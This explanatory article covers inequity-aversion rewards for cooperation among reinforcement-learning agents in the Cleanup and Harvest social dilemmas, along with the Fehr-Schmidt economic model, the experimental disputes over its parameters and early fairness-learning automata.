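# Inequity aversion and other fairness-based rewards for cooperation between learning agents

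## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the two main test games

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 economic model, people lose some satisfaction when they earn less than others and, usually, a smaller amount when they earn more. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, turned that model into a training signal for software agents. It subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever its earnings differed from those of its companions. The penalty was meant to help agents cooperate in situations where those that learn only from their own earnings ruin a shared resource or leave a common job undone. Other researchers have since retested, altered and replaced the penalty, and much of that work uses the same two small video games, Cleanup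 and Harvest.

### What makes a situation a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The best-known example with two players is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with Ann's first and Bob's second:

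| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting means taking the selfish option. Whatever Bob does, Ann earns one more point by defecting: 4 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Bob. If both players follow this reasoning, they earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating.

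Leibo and colleagues label the four payoffs R (both cooperate, here 3), P (both defect, 1), T (defecting against a cooperator, 4) and S (cooperating with a defector, 0). A social dilemma must satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. The last condition rules out games where the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. The distinction matters for any remedy, because lowering the payoff from exploiting a cooperator removes greed but does nothing for a player who defects out of fear. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) keeps these conditions but lets the payoffs differ between players.

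A table becomes unwieldy with five players, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Its two curves show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the other players. In a dilemma, a player earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when only that player cooperates. But the defection curve is higher when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or however many do.

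Hughes and colleagues follow the sociologist Peter Kollock in sorting dilemmas among many people into two classes. In a public goods dilemma, someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone can use, as when farmers maintain a shared irrigation system. In a commons dilemma, each participant gains by overusing a shared resource that can run out, such as a fishery. A training signal that teaches people or programs to solve one kind of dilemma may fail to teach them to solve the other, because a public good requires someone to do unrewarded work and a commons requires everyone to hold back.

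### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, an agent receives an observation, which is the part of the game it can see, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

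"Better" refers to the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now has its value multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The quantity that agent i learns to maximise is therefore the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Leibo and colleagues used a default discount factor of γ = 0.99. Even with a factor this close to 1, an apple 100 steps from now is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps from now is worth less than 0.01.

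The simplest way to train several agents in a shared game is to make them independent learners, each with its own policy and each maximising its own return. An independent learner has no model of how the other agents learn. It treats them as part of the environment, like walls or apples, except that their behaviour keeps changing as they train.

An agent's reward can come from two sources. The extrinsic reward comes from the game, for instance +1 for an apple. An intrinsic reward is a term the designer adds, and in research on inequity aversion it depends on how the other agents are doing. The learning algorithm maximises the sum of the two, but researchers judge the group by its extrinsic reward alone. A selfish learner trains only on its own extrinsic reward.

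A designer could also give every agent the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues had several reasons for not doing so. An agent on a group reward gets credit for what others did, which can leave it idle, and the problem worsens as the group grows. The group total may also be private information. Finally, they wanted to study how agents overcome selfish motives, and an agent that receives the group's total as its own reward has none to overcome.

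Selfish learners do badly in social dilemmas because of both timing and incentives. Defecting benefits the defector immediately, while the harm comes later and falls on everyone. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting earns the most over any sufficiently short stretch of play. An agent in such a game has to connect an action with a consequence hundreds of steps later, which learning algorithms do slowly and with many errors. Even an agent that learned the connection would have little reason to stop defecting. As Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) explain in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, economic theory predicts overuse as long as each user's own share of the damage is smaller than the gain from taking one more unit. Their simulations fit the theory. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, while a group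 went through a phase of exhausting the resource.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues built one game for each class of dilemma. In both, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid. Each agent sees a window of 15 × 15 cells around itself and chooses among eight to ten actions for moving, turning and firing beams. The only positive reward in either game is +1 for eating an apple.

Cleanup is the public goods dilemma. Apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the surface. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. The game starts in that state, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. Agents clean with a beam, which earns them no reward, and they can't collect apples while they are at the river. Once the water is clean, agents must keep cleaning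 one cell every two steps on average to hold the waste at the same level.

The 2018 paper's supplement gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, where x is the river's saturation with waste. Read literally, this would make apples grow fastest when the river is dirtiest. It is almost certainly an error, since the main text describes growth falling as waste builds up, and later descriptions agree. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), growth slows as pollution rises and stops at 40%. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) adds a lower threshold, below which apples grow at the full rate.

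Harvest, the commons dilemma, is an adaptation of the game of Perolat and colleagues. There is no river. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the chance that an apple grows back in an empty cell depends on how many other apples remain within two steps of it (counting horizontal and vertical moves only). The last column follows from the probabilities if the surroundings stay as they are:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
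|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

To see how the dilemma arises, suppose that agents have eaten all but one apple in an isolated patch, and that four empty cells near the last apple could regrow apples. While that apple remains, each cell has a 0.005 chance of regrowth per step, so the patch yields an average of 0.02 apples per step if agents eat each new apple as it appears. With γ = 0.99, these future apples are worth 0.02 × 99, or about 2 apples now. An agent with the patch to itself should therefore leave the last apple, since eating it brings only 1. But if five agents share the harvest equally, the future apples are worth only about 0.4 to each, so each does better by eating the last apple. An agent that holds back may also lose it to a neighbour.

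Hughes and colleagues checked that both games meet the formal conditions by forcing some agents to cooperate or free ride. In Harvest, they made certain agents cooperators by stopping them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. They then trained the agents and plotted the earnings in Schelling diagrams, which had the shape of a social dilemma for both games.

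Both games also have a fining beam. An agent that hits another with it loses 1 point, and the agent that is hit loses 50. A miss has no penalty. Each hit therefore reduces the group's total reward by 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Fining doesn't clean water or grow apples, so it can only help the group by changing what the agents do afterwards.

The beam is one of the rules that later versions changed most. Perolat and colleagues had earlier used a time-out beam that removes an agent from play for 25 steps, and the version of Cleanup in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a widely used collection of test games, removes it for 50. This matters in a commons because an agent in time-out stops eating, which gives the apples time to regrow, while a fined agent can keep eating. The number of players and the field of view also vary. Melting Pot has seven players in Cleanup. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues,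 2025), a faster re-implementation, narrows the view to 11 × 11 cells. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) keeps the fines of 1 and 50 in Harvest but uses seven agents. Raw scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and only comparisons within one set of rules are very informative.

Researchers have kept using both games after moving on from the learning algorithms of 2018. In 2026 experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, selfish learners still rarely clean the river. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests large language models on extended versions of both games that have hidden rules.

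### Measuring how a group does

Researchers report several measures of a group's outcome because no single number captures it when the members have different interests. In the definitions of these measures, Rᵢ is agent i's undiscounted extrinsic return over an episode, and N is the number of agents.

The collective return is the extrinsic reward of the whole group. Papers scale it differently, and Hughes and colleagues use three scales in a single passage. They describe it as a sum and as an average over players, but their formula divides the sum by the number of time steps. A group of five that earns 600 points in 1,000 steps could thus have a collective return of 600, 120 or 0.6.

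Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

It equals 1 when all agents earn the same and 0.2 when one of five agents earns everything. The formula assumes positive earnings, so the result means little when heavy fining brings the total close to zero or below it.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. In Harvest, a low value means that the group ate the apples early and then had none left.

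Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns, high only when the group earns much and nobody is left with little. For Cleanup and Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues compute it as

NW = exp[ (1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + max(Rᵢ, 0)) ] − 1

The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the expression defined for an agent that earns nothing. The formula also treats every negative return as zero, so it scores an agent with large losses from fines the same as one that earned nothing.

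Two invented groups of five agents show how the measures differ. Each group plays Cleanup for 1,000 steps, earns 600 points in total and eats at an even pace. In the equal group, all five agents take turns cleaning the river and earn 120 points each. In the divided group, two agents do the cleaning and earn 15 points each, while the other three stay in the field and earn 190 each.

| Measure | Equal group | Divided group |
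|---|---|---|
| Collective return (sum) | 600 | 600 |
| Equality | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Sustainability | about 500 | about 500 |
| Nash welfare | 120 | 70 |

Unlike collective return and sustainability, equality and Nash welfare distinguish the groups, but they respond differently to changes in what the agents earn. If the two cleaners earned nothing and the eaters earned 200 each, equality would fall only from 0.65 to 0.60, while Nash welfare would fall from 70 to 23. If five agents each found one apple in the whole episode, equality would be a perfect 1.00 but Nash welfare would be only 1.

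That last group also shows a problem with inequity aversion. Agents that all go hungry beside a polluted river are perfectly equal, so a dislike of inequality gives them no reason to clean it. It is therefore far from obvious that adding this dislike to the reward would lead independent learners to clean a river or spare an orchard, or under what conditions it would.

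## Human experiments and the economic model of inequity aversion

Economists faced a similar puzzle with people. In some experiments, almost every participant behaves as if only money mattered. In others, participants give up money to share it equally or to punish someone who took advantage of the group. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) tries to explain both patterns with one formula. It assumes that some people are purely selfish while others dislike inequality, and works out how a mixture of the two would behave in each experiment.

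### The utility function

Suppose that n people receive the payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. Person i's utility, a number that expresses how much i likes the outcome, is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other people j. The first term is i's own money. The second is the envy penalty: add up how far each richer person is ahead of i, divide by the number of other people, and multiply by α. The third is the guilt penalty, which does the same for everyone poorer than i, with β as the weight.

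If three people have 10, 16 and 4 dollars, and the person with 10 has α = 1 and β = 0.5, that person's envy penalty is 1 × 6/2 = 3 and their guilt penalty is 0.5 × 6/2 = 1.5, which leaves a utility of 5.5. The 12-dollar gap between the other two doesn't affect this utility. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion self-centred because people compare others only with themselves. Dividing by n − 1, which is 2 here, keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

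Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. They based β ≤ α on a 1989 study in which Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman asked subjects to rank ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. The subjects strongly disliked having less than the other person, and many also disliked having more, but less intensely. Fehr and Schmidt saw a parallel with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

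Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1 because a person with β = 1 who is ahead of one other person would be willing to burn a dollar just to narrow the gap, which they found very implausible. With β = 0.5, someone in that position would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because giving it away closes the gap by two dollars and the relief from guilt is worth exactly the dollar lost. Fehr and Schmidt put no upper limit on α. A person who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, or $1.25 at α = 4, and some people behave this way in experiments.

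The lower limit, β ≥ 0, excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist, but calculated that including them would make virtually no difference in the games they studied.

For two people, the formula has a second form that makes the later disputes easier to follow:

- when i is ahead: Uᵢ = (1 − β)xᵢ + βxⱼ
- when i is behind: Uᵢ = (1 + α)xᵢ − αxⱼ

An inequity-averse person thus puts a positive weight on the money of someone poorer and a negative weight on the money of someone richer.

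### Bargaining and markets

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. The two players divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount.

Suppose the sum is $10, the offer is $2, and the responder has α = 0.5. Accepting gives a utility of 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1, and rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of $3 gives 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1, so the responder accepts. The break-even share is α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter of the money here, or $2.50. This share rises with α but never reaches one half.

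A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half willingly, while one with a lower β offers only enough to avoid rejection. These predictions fit the data well. Of the 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt collected from earlier experiments, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

The same preferences can lead to very unequal results. Roth and colleagues ran a market experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to trade with one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Within about six rounds the responder was getting everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens however much the players dislike inequality. A proposer who loses the competition ends up behind the responder anyway, so each has a reason to outbid the rest. No single proposer can enforce equality, as a responder in the ultimatum game can by refusing the deal. In the model,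 a dislike of inequality changes the outcome only when a player has a way to make it more equal.

In the dictator game, one person divides the money and the other has no say. With linear penalties, the model predicts that dictators give half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, but in a 1994 study by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt note that a guilt penalty that grows faster than the payoff gap would fix this but would complicate the model.

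### Contributing to a public good

The standard laboratory version of a public goods dilemma has no river and no apples. Each of n players starts with an endowment y and chooses a contribution gᵢ. Every unit contributed pays an amount a to every player, including the contributor, so that player i earns

xᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + … + gₙ), with 1/n < a < 1.

A contributor gets back less than one unit for each unit given, but the group gets more than one. With four players, an endowment of 10 and a = 0.4, each player earns 16 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, the free rider earns 22 and the others earn 12 each.

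A player who holds back one unit while everyone else contributes gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in money, but also moves one unit ahead of each of the others, and the guilt lowers the player's utility by β. Holding back is therefore the better choice if β is below 0.6, or in general if a + β < 1. Fehr and Schmidt prove that a player with a + β < 1 contributes nothing whatever the others do. A player with β = 0.7 will contribute if everyone else does, because contributing gives a utility of 16, while contributing nothing gives 22 − 0.7 × 10 = 15.

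One selfish player is enough to undo this. Suppose three players have α = 1 and β = 0.7, and the fourth is selfish and contributes nothing. The three contributors earn 12 each, 10 less than the free rider, so each has a utility of 12 − 10/3 = 8.7. If one of them stops contributing, that player earns 18, the same as the free rider and 10 more than each remaining contributor, for a utility of 18 − 0.7 × 20/3 = 13.3. Each contributor therefore does better by stopping.

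The general result concerns equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone. If k players have a + β < 1, and k/(n − 1) > a/2, the only equilibrium is one where nobody contributes. In the example, 1/3 is greater than 0.2. Some contributions can survive if, for every player with a + β > 1,

k/(n − 1) < (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

Because α is in the denominator, envy makes cooperation harder here, since contributors tolerate fewer free riders the more they dislike being exploited. Of the 1,042 subjects in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73% contributed nothing in the final round.

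### When players can punish

Fehr and Schmidt then add a second stage, in which players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. Reducing another player's earnings by one unit costs c, which is less than 1. Selfish players would never pay, so the second stage would change nothing if everyone were selfish.

Envious players may pay, since punishing a free rider closes the gap. Suppose that n′ of the players are what Fehr and Schmidt call conditionally cooperative enforcers and that the rest are selfish. An enforcer must satisfy two conditions:

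a + β ≥ 1 and c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)]

The first condition makes the enforcer willing to contribute when everyone else does, and the second makes the threat to punish believable. If both hold, there is an equilibrium in which all players, including the selfish ones, contribute everything.

Take the four players with a = 0.4 again, and let c = 0.2. A single enforcer needs β ≥ 0.6 and α > 1.5. Suppose one player has α = 4 and β = 0.6, and a selfish player contributes nothing while the other three contribute 10. The enforcer pays 2.5 to take 12.5 from the free rider, which brings the two exactly level:

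| | Free rider | Enforcer | Each other contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before punishment | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| After punishment | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12 |

Punishing raises the enforcer's utility from −1.3 to 2.8, even though it costs money and leaves the enforcer with less than the other contributors. The free rider ends up with 9.5 instead of the 16 they would have had by contributing, so a selfish player who foresees the punishment contributes. A lone enforcer with α = 1 would lower their own utility from 8.7 to 7.8 by punishing, so the threat would not be credible. Two players with α = 1 and β = 0.6 can make the threat credible together.

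The same threats of punishment can support any common level of contribution, including zero, so full cooperation is only one of many equilibria. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contributions because these treat everyone alike and produce the most money. An experiment by Fehr and Gächter with groups of four and a = 0.4 gave this argument some support. About 80% of the subjects contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while most of the same subjects contributed close to nothing without it.

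Guilt therefore makes a player willing to contribute, while envy hinders cooperation when players cannot punish each other and supports it when they can. Fehr and Schmidt also expected cooperation to be harder when a public good is worth more to some players than to others, because the most productive outcome is then unequal. They predicted that with enough asymmetry, even punishment would not sustain cooperation.

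### The dispute over the parameters

To test whether a single distribution of α and β could account for behavior in all these games, Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from the offers that ultimatum responders rejected and β from the offers that proposers made. They set α to 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and β to 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. They also assumed that the people with the highest α have the highest β.

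In the punishment game with a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, cooperation is possible in any group of four that includes at least one person with α = 4 or at least two with α = 1. The chance of drawing such a group is 1 − (0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.6³), or 61%. Fehr and Schmidt judged this roughly consistent with the experiment.

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study of loose standards in their field. Shaked had already questioned the theory's explanatory value in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006). Binmore and Shaked complained, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt changed the parameters when they had new data to explain. In three later papers on contracts, 60% of people are assumed to have α = β = 0 and 40% to have α = 2 and β = 0.6.

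In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed the ultimatum data identify a single distribution, and that they had called their 1999 test crude at the time. They said they reduced four types to two because the contract games were otherwise too tedious to solve, and pointed out that they used the same two types in all three papers.

The choice of numbers matters more than this answer suggests. Ultimatum offers show only that many people have β above 0.5, so a value of 0.55 would have fitted the offers as well as 0.6. But with a = 0.4, an enforcer needs β of at least 0.6. At 0.55 nobody would qualify, and the proof would no longer guarantee any cooperation. The simplified population also changes the prediction for the punishment game. One person with α = 2 is enough to enforce contributions, so the chance of a cooperative group rises from 61% to 1 −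 0.6⁴, or 87%.

Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had taken their punishment data from groups that stayed together, which cooperated more than groups whose members changed. Fehr and Schmidt answered that lower contributions would not contradict the model, since it allows equilibria from zero to full contribution. This defence is weak, because in the same reply they reject Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, social norms, arguing that it fits any outcome.

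Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended the model by citing experiments that support inequality aversion as a motive. Binmore and Shaked replied that neither response had challenged any of their factual claims. The critics have the stronger argument about the numbers. This does not affect the propositions, which hold for any α and β that meet the stated conditions. Fehr and Schmidt note that Binmore and Shaked did not dispute the propositions.

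### What people's weights turned out to be

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a stricter test, which was to have the same people play several games and see whether the weights measured in one predict behaviour in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran it with 72 students at Royal Holloway and analysed the 61 whose answers gave clear estimates. Each student played four games once each, with no feedback in between, and was paid for one game drawn at random.

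The researchers calculated α from the smallest offer a student would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. They calculated β from a modified dictator game, in which students chose repeatedly between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. A student who gave up the £20 once the equal payment reached about £12 each would have a β of about 0.4.

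| Weight | Assumed in 1999 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| α below 0.4 | 30% | 31% |
| α from 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% |
| α from 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| α of 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% |
| β below 0.235 | 30% | 29% |
| β from 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% |
| β of 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% |

The measured α values do not differ significantly from the assumed ones, while the β values are somewhat higher. But 23 of the 61 students had a β greater than their α, which the model assumes does not happen. The two weights were also uncorrelated (−0.03), although the 61% calculation depended on a positive correlation between them.

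Blanco and colleagues then used each student's weights to predict four other decisions. Two came from a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, and a third came from a two-player public goods game with a = 0.7, where a student needs a β of at least 0.3 to contribute.

| Decision | Prediction | Students it covers | Students who did it | Among those it covers | Among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
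| Offer half in the ultimatum game | if β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing to the public good | if β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate as first mover | if α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect after the first mover cooperates | if β < 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

For the first three decisions, about as many students acted in a given way as the model predicted, but they were largely not the students it predicted. For example, 13 of the 20 students whose low β should have made them free riders contributed. In the last decision, β helped to predict who would defect, but far more students defected than the model allows.

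Blanco and colleagues suggest that the formula captures a different motive in each game, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to return a favour in another, and that someone who feels one motive strongly doesn't necessarily feel the others strongly. With 61 students and one decision per role, the study could have missed weak correlations between people's behaviour in different games. The findings are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat α and β as fixed traits of a person.

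*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average for α (envy) is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average for β (guilt) is 0.331, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.266 and 0.396. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 population had an average β of 0.315, which is close to the later estimate, but its average α of 0.85 is almost twice as high.

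The assumption that envy (α) outweighs guilt (β) is poorly supported. Only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates have α greater than β. About 40% of the α estimates are zero or negative, and a negative α means that people are glad when someone richer gains. The average α is higher than the average β, but the order reverses when Nunnari and Pozzi correct for possible publication bias, with α falling to 0.340 and β rising to 0.400. They found no compelling evidence of such bias, so the correction may be unnecessary, but the order of the averages is uncertain because it depends on whether the correction is made.

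A person with these average weights would not sustain cooperation in the four-player game. With a = 0.4 and β = 0.331, a + β is well below 1, so the person would free-ride. An α of 0.467 is also far too low for the person to punish alone at c = 0.2. If inequity aversion explains the cooperation observed in experiments, that cooperation must come from people whose weights are well above average, so the spread of weights in a group matters more than the mean.

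### Equality, efficiency or retaliation

The negative estimates of α point to an older objection. Charness and Rabin in 2002, and Engelmann and Strobel in 2004, questioned whether people want equality at all, or would rather increase the total and help whoever has least. An invented choice separates the motives. You receive 10 dollars either way and decide what two other people get:

| | You | Richer person | Poorer person | Total |
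|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 30 | 7 | 47 |
| Option B | 10 | 12 | 6 | 28 |

Option A is better for both of the others and costs you nothing. Someone who cares about the total or about the worst-off would pick it. But a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 has a utility of 4.6 under A and 9.0 under B, so they would pick B, taking a dollar from the poorer person in order to take 18 from the richer one.

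Fehr and Schmidt accept that these experiments revealed a desire to raise the group's overall welfare, and that inequity aversion has limited importance in some of them. But they add that a substantial share of subjects make inequity-averse choices in other experiments. Part of the dispute was about the choice of subjects, since economics students may behave differently from other people in such experiments.

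Concern for the total payoff cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Blanco and colleagues note that Charness and Rabin's full model accounts for rejections by letting people withdraw their concern from someone who has behaved badly.

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may dislike being behind, or may want to retaliate against a greedy proposer. In 1995 Blount separated the two motives by comparing offers made by a person with offers made by a random device. Some responders rejected unequal offers even from the random device, which looks like a pure dislike of inequality. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer.

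Fehr and Schmidt report this result themselves, along with two 1997 studies by Bolton and colleagues that found no effect of intentions. They regard α and β as shorthand that can cover a concern for intentions as well as equality. This shorthand works only when unequal outcomes come from deliberate choices, because the same person has a different α when they come from luck. In line with this, Nunnari and Pozzi found higher values of α in games where players respond to one another than in tasks where one person decides alone, although other differences between the tasks may contribute.

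Later models make retaliation explicit. As Nunnari and Pozzi describe it, a 2019 model by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk has a person weigh their own payoff and another person's as (1 − w)xᵢ + wxⱼ. The weight w depends on whether the person is ahead or behind, as in the 1999 formula, and also on whether the other has just been kind or unkind. Such models are partly meant to sort people into a few types, as Fehr and Schmidt had called for in their 2009 reply. In a later review that Fehr co-wrote, purely self-interested people are a minority, which fits poorly with the 60% in the contract papers. *Social Preferences*, a 2024 survey by Fehr and Charness, also covers merit, luck and the wish to look good to oneself and others, none of which the original formula includes.

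At about the same time as Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a rival model of inequity aversion in which people compare their own payoff with the group's average rather than with each other person's payoff. Suppose three contributors have $12 each and a free rider has $22. The average is $14.50, so each contributor is below it and would like to bring it down. Taking a dollar from the free rider lowers the average as much as taking one from a fellow contributor. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, contributors in this model therefore have no reason to single out the free rider, though in experiments most punishment is by contributors against free riders.

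### From laboratory games to learning agents

These experiments show that many people will pay for a more equal outcome. The propositions give conditions under which such preferences can make cooperation stable, but they don't explain how a group comes to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt say that their model cannot explain how play changes from round to round, and they tested it mostly on final rounds, after subjects had gained experience. Experience can change behaviour a great deal. According to Binmore and Shaked, somewhat fewer than half of inexperienced subjects defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but around 90% do so after about ten trials.

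Laboratory subjects have also read the rules and can work out how a contribution will affect everyone's earnings before they make it, whereas an agent in Cleanup has to learn that cleaning is connected with apples at all. The formula compares final payoffs once, but an agent receives rewards at every step, so a designer who uses the formula has to choose the period over which to compare rewards.

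The human estimates also don't show which weights a designer should use. People in experiments already have their preferences, while a designer can give an agent any α and β, including a β larger than α or above 1. How realistic a weight is for a person doesn't determine whether it helps a group of agents learn to cooperate.

The static results are more useful for making predictions. An agent that uses the fining beam in Cleanup or Harvest loses 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another, so c is 0.02, a tenth of the value in the worked example. If the condition for a lone enforcer carried over to a group of five, an α of 0.09 would make punishment worthwhile, compared with 1.5 in the laboratory example. It may not carry over, partly because a fine is always 50, however small the gap in reward that prompted it. Learning is a larger obstacle, because a selfish person contributes when they foresee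 punishment, but a selfish learner changes its policy only after others have fined it many times, and those others lose reward with each fine.

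## The reward signal and what follows from it mathematically

Inequity-averse learners predate the DeepMind paper. In 2002, Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé described load-balancing agents that they named after Homo Egualis, a label for a person with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck went further in *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (2008), where each agent learns to maximise the value of Fehr and Schmidt's formula.

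### Bargaining agents in 2008

Their agents were learning automata, very simple reinforcement learners that observe nothing except their own feedback. Each automaton has one number to choose, the amount of money to claim, and stores only a bell curve over possible claims. A round has four steps:

1. The automaton picks two claims, the centre of its curve and a random draw from it.
2. The rules of the game turn everyone's claims into money.
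3. The Homo Egualis formula turns the money into utility.
4. The automaton moves the centre of its curve toward the random draw if the draw brought more utility, and away from it otherwise.

De Jong and colleagues gave every agent an α (envy) of 0.6 and, in most runs, a β (guilt) of 0.3. The agents had 100 units to divide and played 10,000 rounds, and each experiment had 1,000 runs. In the two-player ultimatum game, the results were close to Fehr and Schmidt's predictions:

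| Proposer's β | Can the responder reject? | Predicted split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |

They also tried a version with n agents in which each takes a portion in turn and the last gets what remains. In *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, a survey from the same year, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck derive the smallest amount the last agent will accept. If the worst-off agent gets x out of a total of R, the others' combined lead over it is R − nx, so its utility is x − α(R − nx)/(n − 1). The smallest acceptable amount is the x that makes this utility zero, x = αR/(αn + n − 1), which for three agents is 15.8 out of 100. The automata learned to split the money 41, 41 and 18.

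The Nash bargaining game was harder. All agents state their claims at once, and everyone gets nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. A claim just above the best one therefore brings nothing, and at first the automata failed to hold a valid solution in any run. If one of an automaton's two claims was slightly too high, the difference in utility was so large that the centre of its curve could jump by a million. If both were too high, both brought zero and the automaton learned nothing. De Jong and colleagues limited the size of the jumps and made the automaton treat the lower of two failed claims as the better one. With these changes, pairs of agents claimed 48.2 each and held a valid solution in every run.

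The utility function was the same before and after the repair, so a suitable reward was not enough to make the agents learn. The starting point also mattered, because agents that start with a rejected division have no information to learn from. De Jong and colleagues therefore began every run from a valid division, usually an equal one. Agents in Cleanup start in a similar position, since nobody can eat until someone has cleaned.

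### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a bargaining game, all players receive their payoffs at the same time, so the formula can compare them directly. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents eat apples one at a time, so their rewards can come at different steps. Suppose Ann and Bob each eat an apple every 20 steps, with Bob always 10 steps after Ann. They earn the same amount, but a step-by-step comparison would put Ann one apple ahead whenever she eats. Her guilt penalty would be the same as if Bob never ate.

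A comparison of totals since the start of the episode would avoid this, but an early lead would then count in full until the last step. Hughes and colleagues chose something in between. They gave each agent j a smoothed reward, a running sum in which old rewards fade:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

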